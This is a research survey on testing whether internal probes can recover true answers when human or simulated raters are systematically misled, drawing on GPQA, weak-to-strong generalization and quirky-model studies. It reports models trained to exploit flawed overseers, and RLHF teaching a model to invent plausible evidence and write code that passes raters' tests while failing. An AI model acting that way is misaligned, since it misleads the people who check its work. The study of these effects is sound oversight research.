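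Some of this excess probably arises because the vote multiplies the probabilities that the four people gave to each answer, then rescales the products to add up to one. If all four are 80% sure of the same answer, the combined confidence is above 99.9%. That would be reasonable if they had reached their answers independently, but they had all consulted the same assistant and could all have picked up the same mistake from it.

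In one transcript, for example, the question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant asked about individual options in separate conversations, a strategy that others had found useful for exposing the assistant's inconsistencies. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership and said that democratic groups were the most productive. In a fresh conversation, it also rejected authoritarian leadership. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the answer key listed authoritarian. Starting a new conversation doesn't expose an error that the model makes every time, and the model may never have learned the right answer.

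The group with the assistant was wrong on only 22 exam questions and 14 story questions, which is too few to test a probe. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters would not, although their accuracy barely improved as they went. The assisted and unassisted questions were different, so the results cannot show which mistakes the assistant caused.

### Non-experts with the web and plenty of time

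A rater who doesn't know an answer can often look it up. David Rein and colleagues (2023) therefore set out to write biology, physics and chemistry questions that a web search would not answer. They called the result GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A.

Rein described the process in an account published by NYU. An expert wrote each question, and another expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a second expert tried it. Three skilled non-experts, who had expertise in other fields, also attempted each question. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives the example of physicists attempting chemistry questions. The non-experts could use the web and earn large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The dataset cost about $120,000, and experts earned almost $100 an hour.

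The expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the validator afterwards described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%:

0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74

The non-experts scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

Most model developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. It also had to have at most one correct answer from the three non-experts. Artificial Analysis wrongly attaches the 65% and 34% figures to this subset. Rein gives 65% for the complete set, and 34% is impossible on Diamond because its selection rule limits the non-experts' average to 33.3%. Comparing a probe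 with these non-experts on Diamond would fall into the selection trap, so a researcher should use the complete set or collect new answers.

The non-experts' answers are attractive as rater labels because haste or a missing page can't explain the mistakes. But the mistakes may not be systematic. Like those of the hurried readers, they may be scattered guesses, since we would also see 34% accuracy if non-experts worked out 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. However, people who search for the same phrase will often land on the same web page and may misread it in the same way.

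No one seems to have published how often GPQA's non-experts chose the same wrong option. A researcher could use the test suggested for hurried readers, pairing people who got the same question wrong and checking whether more than a third of the pairs chose the same option. The test also works on Diamond, because the selection rule depends on how many non-experts were right, not on which wrong options the others chose. Every Diamond question supplies at least one such pair, and with 198 pairs, a match rate above about 40% would be hard to explain by luck. The researcher would need to know which option each person picked, not just whether they were right.

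### When the model overtakes the experts

Models have since outscored the experts who checked GPQA. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 50.25%. As of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have little room to rise. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls this way of building benchmarks obsolete, since it relied on finding short text questions that human experts answer better than models do.

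Sandwiching also relied on experts to settle who is right, and they can no longer do that with much authority when a model scores 95% on Diamond. On the nine or so questions where the best model disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong. Rein expected this, writing that once models pass the rate at which experts agree, further gains increasingly come from predicting the question writers' mistakes, though he thought such mistakes were rare on Diamond.

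The questions still have a mostly sound answer key and wrong answers from non-experts. The problem for testing internal signals is that current models plainly know most of the answers, so a researcher can simply ask the model and a probe has almost nothing to add. At 95% accuracy, a probe could improve on the model's stated answer on only about nine questions, and some of those may have faulty keys.

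A researcher could use a weaker model. Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, scores 50% on Diamond in Vals AI's tests, between the non-experts and the experts. But it probably can't answer many of the questions it gets wrong, so those questions would fail the knowledge check. Or the researcher could train a strong model on the non-experts' answers until it repeats their mistakes, then test whether a probe still recovers the correct answers. This is closer to the original worry about RLHF, but it would need more than Diamond's 198 questions. Those questions have also been public since 2023, so a recent model may have been trained on some of the answers.

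### Locating the error

A multiple-choice answer also doesn't show why the rater chose it. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, consists of longer solutions in which experts have marked the errors.

| Dataset | Subject | Source of the solutions | What experts recorded about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | Models wrote them, and the errors are the models' own | A description of the error |
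| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Experts wrote the flawed ones | The first error |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Models wrote the correct and flawed ones | The first error |
| Python650 | Coding | Models argued for and against proposed programs | What was wrong with a faulty argument |
| CELS | Lojban, surgery and US law | Models wrote four for each question | A verdict and critique for each sentence |

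Some of the flaws are natural errors. The researchers prompted models to insert the others, and experts then reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them. Recchia and colleagues warn that such flaws may differ from those a deceptive model would produce.

They asked models to judge whether a solution, argument or sentence was correct and, if it was flawed, to identify the error. The strongest models they tried, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from 2025. Humans had the clearest lead in Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Experts in Lojban did better than every model except o3, which nearly matched them, identifying the error in 86.6% of flawed sentences compared with their 86.7%. In law, surgery and the basic coding task, experts were better at telling correct work from flawed work, but by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too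 little to count as a real difference. Later models have probably closed the remaining gap.

In science and mathematics, Recchia and colleagues used o3 instead of people for the "expert baseline". They gave it the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to find the first error. In science, its description of the error matched the experts' 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model without the correct solution. A model may therefore miss an error that it can recognise when given the correct solution.

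On the medical questions, a single clinician scored far below the best model at judging solutions, with an F1 of 0.548 compared with 0.937. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. Since 62 of the 222 solutions were correct, a judge who accepted everything would score 0.44, not much less than the clinician. The clinician also identified the error in only 34% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. The gold labels came from several clinicians, so individual clinicians could serve as the misled raters on this dataset, with the panel's labels as the answer key. However, the questions were chosen to be difficult for models, so the results are weak evidence of how often clinicians are misled in ordinary work.

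As with code reviews, recording where the error is lets researchers check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. Suppose a solution to a dosage problem uses the right formula in its second step but converts milligrams wrongly in its fourth. A judge who distrusts the formula and a judge who spots the conversion error will both reject the solution, but the first would also reject a correct solution that used the same formula. In the tests on GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but was worse at identifying the errors.

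One part of Python650 isolates this problem with arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misdescribe what the program does or where it fails. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of these arguments, and the human experts did so for 26%. Some of the difficulty comes from the scoring. Another Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the recorded one, and two competent people may describe a bad argument differently, so a mismatch suggests a wrong reason but does not prove it.

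The same records could help test a probe. A researcher can feed the model a solution one step at a time and take the probe's score after each step. A probe that detects the error should give similar scores to the correct and flawed versions until the wrong step appears, and different scores afterwards. If the flawed version scores lower from the beginning, the probe is responding to something else, such as the writer's style. *FindTheFlaws* doesn't include verdicts from non-experts, so a builder would have to recruit non-experts to judge the solutions. Recchia and colleagues suggest using weaker models as judges, which avoids that need.

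### A question with no experts

A testbed needs no experts if the true answer is already on record. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The gold labels came from the bloggers' self-reported gender in an existing collection of blogs. Some bloggers may have misreported their gender, but they reported it years before the annotators made their guesses, so the labels are unusually independent of the raters.

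The raters were five native English speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing. Their labels were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs and 53.8% accurate on 48 training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues say that these labels had "perfect consistency". They probably mean, as elsewhere in the paper, that the labels didn't contradict one another, for example by calling post A more likely than post B to be a man's and also the reverse. The five raters probably didn't agree on every pair, because their accuracy on the training pairs could then have been 25 out of 48 (52.1%) or 26 out of 48 (54.2%), but not 53.8%. That figure fits 129 correct labels out of 240, or five separate labels for each pair.

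The method that competed with them, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses the probabilities that a language model gives to possible labels. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. If *yᵢ* is the label for item *xᵢ*, the score of a set of labels is

*U* = *α* × Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled items) − *I*

where *I* counts contradictions and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose there are four pairs. Under one set of labels, the model sees a pattern and gives each label a probability of 0.8, so the sum is 4 × log 0.8 ≈ −0.9. Under a set with no pattern, each probability is 0.5 and the sum is about −2.8, so the method prefers the first set. Giving every item the same label would also be easy to predict, which is why the score penalises contradictions.

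Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape a poor start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search continues. The researchers then use the finished labels to prompt or train the model.

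On the blog posts, the method reached 79.7% accuracy without human labels. The same model reached 80.5% with gold labels, which serves as the knowledge check. With the annotators' 60% as the floor, the performance gap recovered is (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60), or about 0.96. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse.

This is some of the best evidence so far that an internal signal can beat human raters on a task they do badly. If the method had recovered what people would guess instead of the truth, it should have scored about 60%. But that argument is strong only if people share a definite opinion about these posts, for example if they would all attribute a post about football to a man. If they were mostly guessing, the model had no coherent human opinion to imitate, so it was easy for the method to avoid finding a human simulator.

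Wen and colleagues report only the averages, but the five individual labels for each pair could settle this. If every label had an independent 60% chance of being right, at least four of the five annotators would be wrong on about 9 of the 100 test pairs. A much larger number would mean that the annotators shared misconceptions, and the method's accuracy on those pairs would show whether it reproduces them.

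Wen and colleagues also tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that had learned only what people believe should do badly on these questions. The method reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for training on gold labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. Nobody collected rater labels in this test. The model may also have seen the questions during its original training, though Wen and colleagues point out that it scored only about 60% without help.

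The method can find only distinctions that already stand out in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing made that preference stand out in the model, and the method did no better than guessing. A more worrying possibility is that another distinction stands out more than truth. When Canavan and colleagues created such cases, a similar method that needs less compute was no more reliable than the other techniques they tried.

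## Simulated raters with built-in errors

A researcher who uses a simulated rater chooses the pattern of its errors in advance, instead of having to work out afterwards whether human raters' mistakes followed one. The researcher can also label thousands of items cheaply and change one property of the errors while keeping the others fixed. The drawback is that people may never make the errors the researcher has chosen.

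### Rules in place of people

Mallen and colleagues wrote a false rule for each of 12 sets of two-answer questions. They trained language models to answer truthfully when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow the false rule when the name is Bob. They trained eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
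|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this sum correct? | Whether its first digit is one too high |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this the right answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

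Some of these rules resemble human mistakes more than others. Many people might think New York City is the capital of New York State, but hardly anyone adds two numbers correctly and then raises the first digit of the sum by one. Mallen and colleagues used the same digit rule for subtraction, so Bob accepts 52 − 38 = 24. A child who misunderstands subtraction is more likely to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and get 26. A rule based on that misconception would be just as easy to program.

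In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's output are the same, so the probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested it on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. The best method was an ordinary supervised probe that received the activations for both possible answers to each question. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained on Bob's false labels and one trained on true labels.

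In a harder test, they trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 86% for the negation rule and 81% for the addition rule, but only 40% for the science questions.

These results depend on probing the right layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance, measured on the kind of question the probe was trained on. A developer could choose a layer this way without knowing the answers to Bob's questions.

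The methods that need no labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search and a related method, which looks for the main direction of difference between statements and their negations, each recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions. Without labels, a developer could also fit them to the hard questions that nobody can check. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the questions, contrast-consistent search recovered 15% and the related method 36%, even though the researchers used true labels to decide which end of each scale meant "true".

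Both methods were also sensitive to wording. With one base model, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single wording of each question with a mixture of ten or more. Contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero, and the related method fell from 59% to 6%. The best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. When every prompt ended by asking whether a statement was factually correct, the unsupervised methods recovered to 52% and 64%, respectively.

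Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model was answering as Bob, without using the right answers. They recorded the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector was less accurate where the model gave Alice and Bob similar answers, which suggests it was not simply detecting Bob's name.

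### What training in the errors makes easy

The quirky models learn the true answers and the false rule together. Training on Alice's prompts encourages the model to compute the truth, and the name in every prompt shows which answer to give. A model trained only on misled raters' labels may lack both that encouragement and that cue. Mallen and colleagues suggest that future experiments use more natural feedback, with no obvious sign of which labels are reliable. They also warn that training may have overwritten some of the model's natural workings, and that the new knowledge didn't have to compete with much else for space. They consider it implausible that a model keeps a separate record of what every possible person believes.

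The test is also easier than the vault problem, in which the direct translator and the human simulator agree on everything people can check. Bob's rule is wrong on easy questions too. For example, real raters would probably label 27 + 45 = 72 as true, but Bob labels it false, so training on the true label penalises a probe that simulates Bob.

A closer imitation would use a rater who is reliable on easy items and systematically wrong on hard ones. For example, a simulated rater could do the first carry in a sum correctly and forget every later one. A probe trained on sums with at most one carry would then get only correct labels, which would fit both addition and the rater's version of it. Testing the probe on longer sums with two or more carries would show which it had learned.

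Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's false labels in Bob's prompts, which is closer to training on misled raters. When they applied these probes to Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to tracking the model's true answers. So the false rule seems to remain readable even when the model isn't using it, and a probe trained on false labels can find it.

### Small models as raters

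A small language model used as a rater makes its own mistakes, so nobody has to write a rule to generate them. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on gold labels for a task, then had it label new items and trained a much larger model on those labels. They tested this on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. On the preference data, large models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a training term that rewards the student model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest rater and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

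Without that term, the large models copied some of the small model's errors. They often agreed with it on more items than it got right. If a rater is right on 70% of items and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the rater's errors on at least 10%. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than the rater, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The student seems to have learned something close to the intended task first and the rater's mistakes afterwards.

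Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues doubt that this will hold when people supervise more capable models, because human mistakes will probably be easier for future models to imitate than these mistakes were for the students. They call this difference imitation saliency.

The other main difference they list is pretraining leakage. The large models were pretrained on a lot of human writing about tasks like these, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in such text. To test this, they used an old image-recognition network to label photographs, then trained probes with those labels on newer networks that had learned from images without labels. The old network was 56.6% accurate and the better of the two probes reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap. Leakage of human labels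 therefore can't explain every case where a student surpasses its rater.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested whether a student would imitate its rater's mistakes by changing those mistakes while keeping the rater's accuracy the same. They extracted activations from a language model reading science questions and trained a rater that could use only some of the activation values. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the rater exactly, and it became hardly more accurate than the rater.

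They then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that rater's. This time, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of an easily imitated rater, the student learned the rater's systematic errors but not the random flips, so its accuracy roughly matched the rater's.

In the most extreme version, they added the small model's verdict to the question, with a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating the verdict. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, though this varied between tasks. The student presumably had the same relevant knowledge as before, but it still learned to copy the verdict.

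That experiment examined the model's answers rather than its activations. Another result from the same study suggests that the activations may preserve more of the truth. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained on gold labels was 72% accurate on the original large model. After the researchers trained that model on a small model's flawed labels, a new gold-trained probe reached 78%. Training the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. Learning from an unreliable rater had made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, but the probe still needed gold labels, and the rater's mistakes were of a kind that are hard for a large model to imitate. The obvious next test is to repeat this with the rater's verdict written into the prompt.

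Later work helps explain why equally accurate raters can produce such different students. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by fitting a linear function, which includes some kinds of probe. In the simplest case, the rater's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot:

rater's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = *A* + inherited part

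Both errors are average squared errors, and *A* is the error the student would make with perfect labels. Suppose *A* is 1 and two raters each have an error of 5. If the student filters out 4 of the first rater's 5, its error is 2. If it filters out only 1 of the second rater's 5, its error is 5, the same as the rater's. A model that has read many people who hold a common misconception is likely to inherit it from a rater rather than filter it out.

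Li and Cai also construct two cases in which the raters' labels and all the unlabelled data are identical, but the truth differs. Learning from a given rater reduces the error in one case and increases it in the other. A developer cannot tell which case they are in from any amount of unlabelled data, but can from a small number of correct labels. Their results do not cover training a whole language model, where the student's behaviour is no longer linear.

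*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other explanations researchers have offered for why students surpass their raters. The student may be able to represent more than the rater, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before it learns the rater's errors. These mechanisms seem to offer little protection against a mistake that is simpler to learn than the truth, such as "accept any answer that contains a quotation".

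Two papers from 2025 describe limits of this kind. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* considers raters whose judgments rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a demographic group, that correlated with the right answer in their training data. It works out when a student model trained on their labels outperforms them, and proposes a remedy for when it doesn't. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* shows that, under its assumptions, simply training on a weak model's labels does not lead to the true answer, even with more data. In its experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

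When a student does surpass its rater, the improvement may not all come from hidden knowledge. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the average accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model used as the rater | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on the rater's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on gold labels | 86.3% |

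The small models had already been trained for each task, so they began with higher accuracy than their students. Goel and colleagues found that the student was right on 42.2% of the items that the rater got right and the gold-trained large model got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge the student gained from the rater. The student was also right on 71.9% of the items that the rater got wrong and the gold-trained model got right. Only the second group shows a student overcoming its rater's mistakes, so researchers should report the two groups separately.

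One method that AI agents found for Wen, Qiu and colleagues begins with contrast-consistent search on the large model's activations. It weights training items much more heavily when the resulting probe agrees with the small model's label than when it disagrees. Further training then rewards the model for giving the same verdict when two answers swap places. This method recovered 93% of the gap on human preference data.

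The probe used no gold labels, but the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and saw a score based on gold labels each time. Those labels influenced the choice of method, so the 93% is too optimistic an estimate for new data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method overall recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code without being redesigned. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made results on code worse.

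### Flaws written into an overseer

Rules can also imitate how a rater checks something instead of the verdict they reach. Researchers have done this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses. Another program, the overseer, estimates that score by repeatedly querying which of two words is closer to the clue.

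Suppose the clue is "river", the good words include "boat" and "bank", and one of the bad words is "bridge". If the guesser ranks "bridge" first, the true score is zero. An overseer that never checks "bridge" may still award the clue two points.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Assistance that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Laziness | The overseer doesn't go through the good words | The model names the words its clue is meant to suggest |
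| Negligence | The overseer ignores some of the bad words | A second model points out a bad word that the guesser would pick too early |
| Bias | The overseer misjudges which word is closer | Neither kind of assistance |

The overseer's code guarantees these matches between flaws and remedies, so they are not discoveries about people. But they show the advantage of simulating the process. A rater who forgets to check something needs a different remedy from one who checks it and judges it wrongly, and an internal signal may also help more with one of these errors than the other.

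The researchers also rewarded the model for misleading the overseer:

reward = overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − score from a flawless overseer)

With α at 0.375 and an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, the true score fell by about 0.65 words while the overseer's score fell by only 0.05, a drop that someone watching only that score would hardly have noticed. When the model had to name its target words, seeing an effect required a more negligent overseer and a stronger incentive. This setup lets researchers test whether a method still works when a model is actively searching for errors the rater misses.

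These experiments tested ways of assisting the overseer and did not test probes. Testing a probe would require a separate check that the clue-giving model knows the truth, which here depends on how the guessing program measures similarity. The model may represent that poorly. Coding tasks avoid this difficulty because the truth is whether a program works. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used a similar simulated rater for code, replacing the code reviewer with two tests.

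### An opinion that nobody rewarded

Burns and colleagues wrote the rater's verdict into the question, and training rewarded the model for repeating it. In the mathematics test by Canavan and colleagues, nothing rewarded agreement with a character's randomly assigned opinion, but the opinion still lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense lowered accuracy by less than two points for most methods.

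The methods included probes and prompting the model. Canavan and colleagues think the character's opinion did more damage because it stands out more to the model.

Their other test used political claims from a fact-checking website, and the claims' truth was unrelated to their political leaning. Nearly every method sorted the claims by leaning even when the prompt was about truth. The exceptions combined many directions of variation in the model's activations instead of relying on one. On a set of online comments, nearly every method also tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

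For the probes trained without labels, Canavan and colleagues used gold labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", so choosing the wrong end can't explain the failures. They did not test methods that train the whole model.

Neither experiment simulates a rater completely, because nobody trained on the character's opinions and the opinions were unrelated to the truth. Real raters are usually right, so their opinions would be harder to separate from the truth. A researcher could test this by collecting verdicts from people and showing the model each item with the verdict, without it, and with the opposite verdict. If the probe's answer changes with the verdict, the probe is at least partly detecting the rater's opinion.

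### Comparing the simulation with people

Researchers can check a simulated rater by giving the same items to a modest number of people. They can first compare two error rates between the simulated rater and the people: how often they accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

A small model that fails on 20% of items may be a poor substitute for human raters who fail on a different 20%. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare questions and rank them by difficulty. Its rankings agreed fairly well with human difficulty ratings in mathematics, but for some language tasks they matched other measures of difficulty poorly. GPT-4 tended to rank longer questions as harder, although the extra text sometimes made them easier for small models. The researchers also warn that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Mallen and colleagues advise against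 treating their models' accuracy as a guide to what people find difficult.

On multiple-choice questions, the simulator should also choose the same wrong options as people. Error consistency doesn't measure this, because it counts two judges as agreeing whenever both are wrong. Goel and colleagues' CAPA uses the same formula but defines agreement as choosing the same option.

Suppose a person and a simulator each answer 1,000 questions with four options and get the same 400 wrong, so their error consistency is 1. If they had the same accuracy but answered independently, they would both choose the right option on 36% of questions and the same wrong option on about 5%, for an expected agreement of 0.413. If the simulator's wrong choices match the person's only a third of the time, as random choices among the three wrong options would, the observed agreement is 0.733 and CAPA is (0.733 − 0.413)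 / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.55. CAPA reaches 1 only if they choose the same wrong option every time.

CAPA can also use the probabilities that each judge gives to the options instead of counting identical choices, which distinguishes a judge who is 99% sure of an answer from one who is 51% sure. This matters because several methods for learning from weak models rely on the rater's confidence. Burns and colleagues found that their small models' confidence usually matched their accuracy. But in Bowman and colleagues' exam experiments, groups of people working with an assistant were overconfident in the answers they were surest of. A method that relies on confident labels may therefore work well with a small model and fail with such people.

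The natural benchmark for any of these comparisons is the average agreement between two people on the same items, not a perfect score, because people also disagree with one another. If pairs of people have an average CAPA of 0.35 and the simulator has 0.33 with each person, the simulator resembles a person about as closely as another person does. If the simulator has only 0.10, it lacks most of the pattern that people share.

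A simulator that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other may also misrepresent their errors. Suppose 70% of people accept a particular wrong answer. Two people chosen at random give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a simulator that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. It is wrong every time on that item, while people are wrong 70% of the time. If only 30% of people accept the answer, the simulator never makes the mistake. A better simulator would accept each answer about as often as people do, which a researcher can check by collecting several human verdicts per item.

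The evidence that language models reproduce human mistakes is mixed. Goel and colleagues cite work in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. They also cite work suggesting that human annotators sometimes share biases found in AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers. But in their own experiments, nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

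One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against Llama's 51%). People may also share blind spots with a model, but they have no reason to share this leniency toward Qwen's answers. When a model serves as the simulated rater, it should therefore judge answers from several unrelated model families, so that the researcher can see whether its mistakes depend on which model wrote the answer.

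## Models trained to win raters' approval

In real training, a model's outputs change in response to the rater, an important effect that a simulated rater with fixed errors leaves out. A programmer who overlooks one kind of bug will approve many more faulty programs if training makes that bug common. Wen and colleagues, whose study supplied the Belphins example, measured this effect by having people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Their experiment is the most direct test of the worry behind these testbeds, though other researchers have disputed what it shows.

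### Correct, approved and rewarded

The study separates three rewards, each of which scores a model's output.

| Reward | Reading task | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The chosen option matches the gold label | The program passes all the tests for its problem, 34 on average |
| Human judgment | A reader with three minutes thinks the answer is right | A programmer with ten minutes thinks the program works |
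| Training proxy | A reward model gives the answer a high score | The program passes the two simplest tests |

Training optimizes only the proxy. Wen and colleagues expected the proxy to share some of people's weaknesses, so that outputs exploiting it would also mislead human raters. But exploiting a proxy doesn't always mislead people. In an older experiment they cite, a model learned to exploit a simple automatic score for summaries, but the summaries were barely readable and wouldn't have convinced anyone they were good.

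For the reading task, the researchers reduced each QuALITY question to the right option and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose an option and argued for it. They trained it against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgments of arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and the general one on users' comparisons of pairs of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they trained a coding model of similar size on APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems.

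### People's verdicts before and after

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers, gave them practice questions, and dropped those who did badly, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. The remaining 35 were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten of 20 programming students passed a similar screening. The final raters were therefore probably harder to mislead than the people who first signed up. They earned more for correct verdicts, and the programmers could run the code on their own tests.

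The raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They stated their confidence that each output was correct, and a confidence above 50% counted as approval.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
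| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per setting. Each reading question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times, and the comparison is between two arguments for the same false conclusion. No rater saw the same question twice, so different people usually judged the two arguments.

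An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, so if these raters decided which end of an unlabelled probe's scale meant "true", they would choose the wrong end even if the probe separated true from false perfectly.

The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters don't explain the results. The raters didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

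Raters' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or quoted something irrelevant. Its faulty programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on running tests. In one pair, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and raters could easily find its mistake. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the raters wrote.

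Arguments can also mislead people without any such training. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The published figures imply that adding an explanation supporting the answer raised acceptance of right answers from about 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%. With around 100 wrong answers judged per group, the second increase could easily be due to chance. The reading experiment found much larger increases, of 23 to 24 points, though the tasks and people differ too much for a close comparison.

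### Two tests in place of a programmer

Wen and colleagues based the programming proxy on a pilot study, in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS, defined as those that the most programs from the untrained model could pass.

The proxy's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. People's verdicts correlated with the truth at only 0.49.

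These figures also show that the raters' errors were systematic. If two raters had nothing in common except some ability to recognise working programs, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. It was actually 0.63, so they must have made many of the same mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to the proxy. If it agreed with people only because both tend to be right, its correlation with them could not exceed 0.49, even if it were always right. The correlation is 0.59, so the proxy must share some of their mistakes. It never rejects a working program, because a program that passes all the tests also passes the two simplest. The shared mistakes must therefore involve faulty programs, with people more likely to accept those that pass the simple tests. A testbed needs this kind of error, and few of the other simulated raters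 have comparable evidence behind them.

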